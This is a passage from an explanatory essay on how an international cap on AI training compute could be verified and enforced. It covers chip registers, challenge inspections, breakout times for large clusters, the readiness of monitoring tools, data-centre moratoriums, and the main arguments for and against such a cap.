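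Any set of interconnected chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. At the time, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Small undeclared clusters could do some unmonitored training but would be impractical for a forbidden run.

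Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. That is two days less than xAI says it took to build Colossus. A government that started a secret retrofit when the agreement took effect could have it almost ready when the first register was due. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, with 10 days to declare and centralise data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They worry that stages would give governments more opportunities to hide chips. Even so, an early deadline for the biggest sites seems worthwhile, because those sites would allow the fastest breakout and intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

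Once the first register is complete, governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The notice is much more useful than the updates against a fast builder, since a 90-day cycle could miss most of a 122-day project.

If the coalition suspected an undeclared site, it could call a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. A cluster of about 29,000 H100s could complete a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, but the limit is deliberately cautious. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much compute to train its R1 model, which anyone can download. The original Colossus would have passed the limit within hours but would have needed another 146 days to match the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. An overseer would therefore have more time to act before a run became dangerous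 than before it passed the limit.

The gap is smaller for bigger clusters. Colossus 2, for example, could match Grok 4's run in 13 days. The gap also shrinks as algorithms improve. At the rate that researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated, in four or five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed to about a seventh.

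For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and say restricting research is normally a bad idea. But without these restrictions, any fixed cap would gradually stop working, however well inspectors enforced it. In an emergency, the coalition's technical head could lower the limits immediately, but governments would have to approve the change within 30 days. That is quick enough to respond to a new discovery, but a lower limit would bring many more small clusters under supervision.

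The decision stage is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the US and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both could still gather intelligence independently, and Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. That might save an overseer the months needed to collect proof, but the other superpower would still have to decide how to respond.

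### How soon the tools could be ready

Inspectors already inside a building can prevent a forbidden run far more easily than inspectors who must first find it, but they need a way to tell what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates how long governments would need to design and introduce dozens of tools for this. The table lists some of them, with the number of consecutive 122-day builds that would fit into each period.

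| Tool | Time to make ready | 122-day builds in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Up to 3 |
| Joint monitoring of goods entering and leaving data centres | Under 2 years | Up to 6 |
| Sensors that measure chips' power use and network traffic | 1–3 years | 3–9 |
| Location checks by timed signal | 2–4 years | 6–12 |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | 1–5 years | 3–15 |
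| A data centre that both sides trust to run such checks | 1–6 years | 3–18 |
| Tamper-resistant devices that control what a chip can do | 2–5 years | 6–15 |
| Software that blocks the calculations used in training | 2–15 years, if it is possible at all | 6–45 |

These are quick estimates, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. The estimates also assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the tools would probably take longer with ordinary government interest. As of late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring features inside chips, which they thought were still two to five years away.

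The comparison with build times is only partly fair, because a government has to develop each tool once, not for every new cluster. But if it started development only after the cap was agreed, companies might finish several generations of clusters before the tools existed.

Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check whether a data centre is drawing power. If inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, the draft agreement falls back on the simplest method and requires the operator to switch them off. This would make a cap possible before more advanced tools were ready, but it could force companies to shut down services that many people use.

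Limiting the network between chips could avoid some of those shutdowns. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions. An inspector could therefore have an operator divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still generate text for users. Scher and Thiergart think that this probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's code.

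The limit would greatly lengthen breakout time. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 63 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a violator would first have to rewire the cluster in view of the inspectors' cameras. This would give an overseer some of the warning that construction provides at a new site. Training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit, though, and the limit might fail altogether if those methods worked well enough for the largest models.

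### Bans on new data centres

Some American towns and counties have placed moratoriums on building data centres, usually over electricity, water or noise. These pauses mostly change where companies put their chips rather than how much compute they have. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, instead. As long as factories keep making chips and companies can install them elsewhere, a local pause may delay a cluster without preventing it.

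A halt on new grid connections would have a similar weakness, since it could encourage more companies to run their clusters on gas turbines, as xAI did.

Even a national ban on new sites would let operators expand existing ones and train models there. An operator could raise a site's computing capacity without using more electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

A wide enough construction moratorium could still support a cap. It would leave inspectors fewer new sites to watch, and let officials legally stop work at a suspicious site without proving what its owner planned to train. To limit how much compute is built, and not just where, it would have to cover most of the places where a company could build, or come with limits on chip production.

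### The case against a cap

A country that paused on its own might fall behind rivals abroad. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore argue for a global agreement that rewards members with access to chips and places export controls on countries that stay out. Baker and colleagues add that verification could make governments more willing to accept limits, since each could check that the others weren't exploiting its restraint.

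This answers the objection only if the leading countries want a cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to one, although tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These would be useful even without a cap, because they would help an overseer detect violations faster later.

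*Lost benefits.* Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They would let companies keep running existing models and would exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. General-purpose models would still be held back, because the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers were already using in 2025. Whether these losses are justified depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe seems. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them, but someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably disagree.

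Waiting to impose a cap until the danger is clearer would avoid needless restrictions if the danger turned out to be small. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved considerably since then. If a current model can do a large share of AI research, a cap on training runs would not stop people from using it to speed up the creation of superintelligence.

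Waiting also adds to the number of installed clusters, and those leave an overseer the least time.

A cap that forbids large runs but lets companies keep buying chips would become easier to break every year as their stockpiles grew. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition limit annual chip production, allowing for replacements and modest growth. They also considered destroying the existing chips and closing the factories. That might stretch breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the services the chips now provide. They chose monitoring instead because they think inspectors can track the chips well enough.

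Hidden chips are the main threat to a cap on compute. About a million H100-equivalents may be unaccounted for. If one actor had secretly gathered a tenth of them into a working cluster, its breakout time would be 29 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall when the total rises. They therefore disagree with people who argue that old chips will soon matter little because factories produce so many new ones.

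Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. A government could expel the inspectors, reconnect its chips and start training. The overseer would know about the expulsion immediately, so it would have the full 29 days to respond if the cluster were like the original Colossus, or 2.7 days if it were like Colossus 2, plus any time the government spent rewiring.

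The proposed response begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. Sanctions are unlikely to work within a month. Other countries could act faster by disabling a data centre, and the draft would concentrate chips in known facilities partly to make this easier. But an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and a violator might doubt that anyone would carry one out. The threat could still deter smaller countries, and companies whose own government supported the cap.

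A government could order a domestic cluster's power cut in a day, but a legal dispute like the one over xAI's turbines at Southaven could hold up the order for more than a year. A cap that required inspectors' approval before each large run would avoid part of this problem, because a dispute would delay the developer instead of the overseer.
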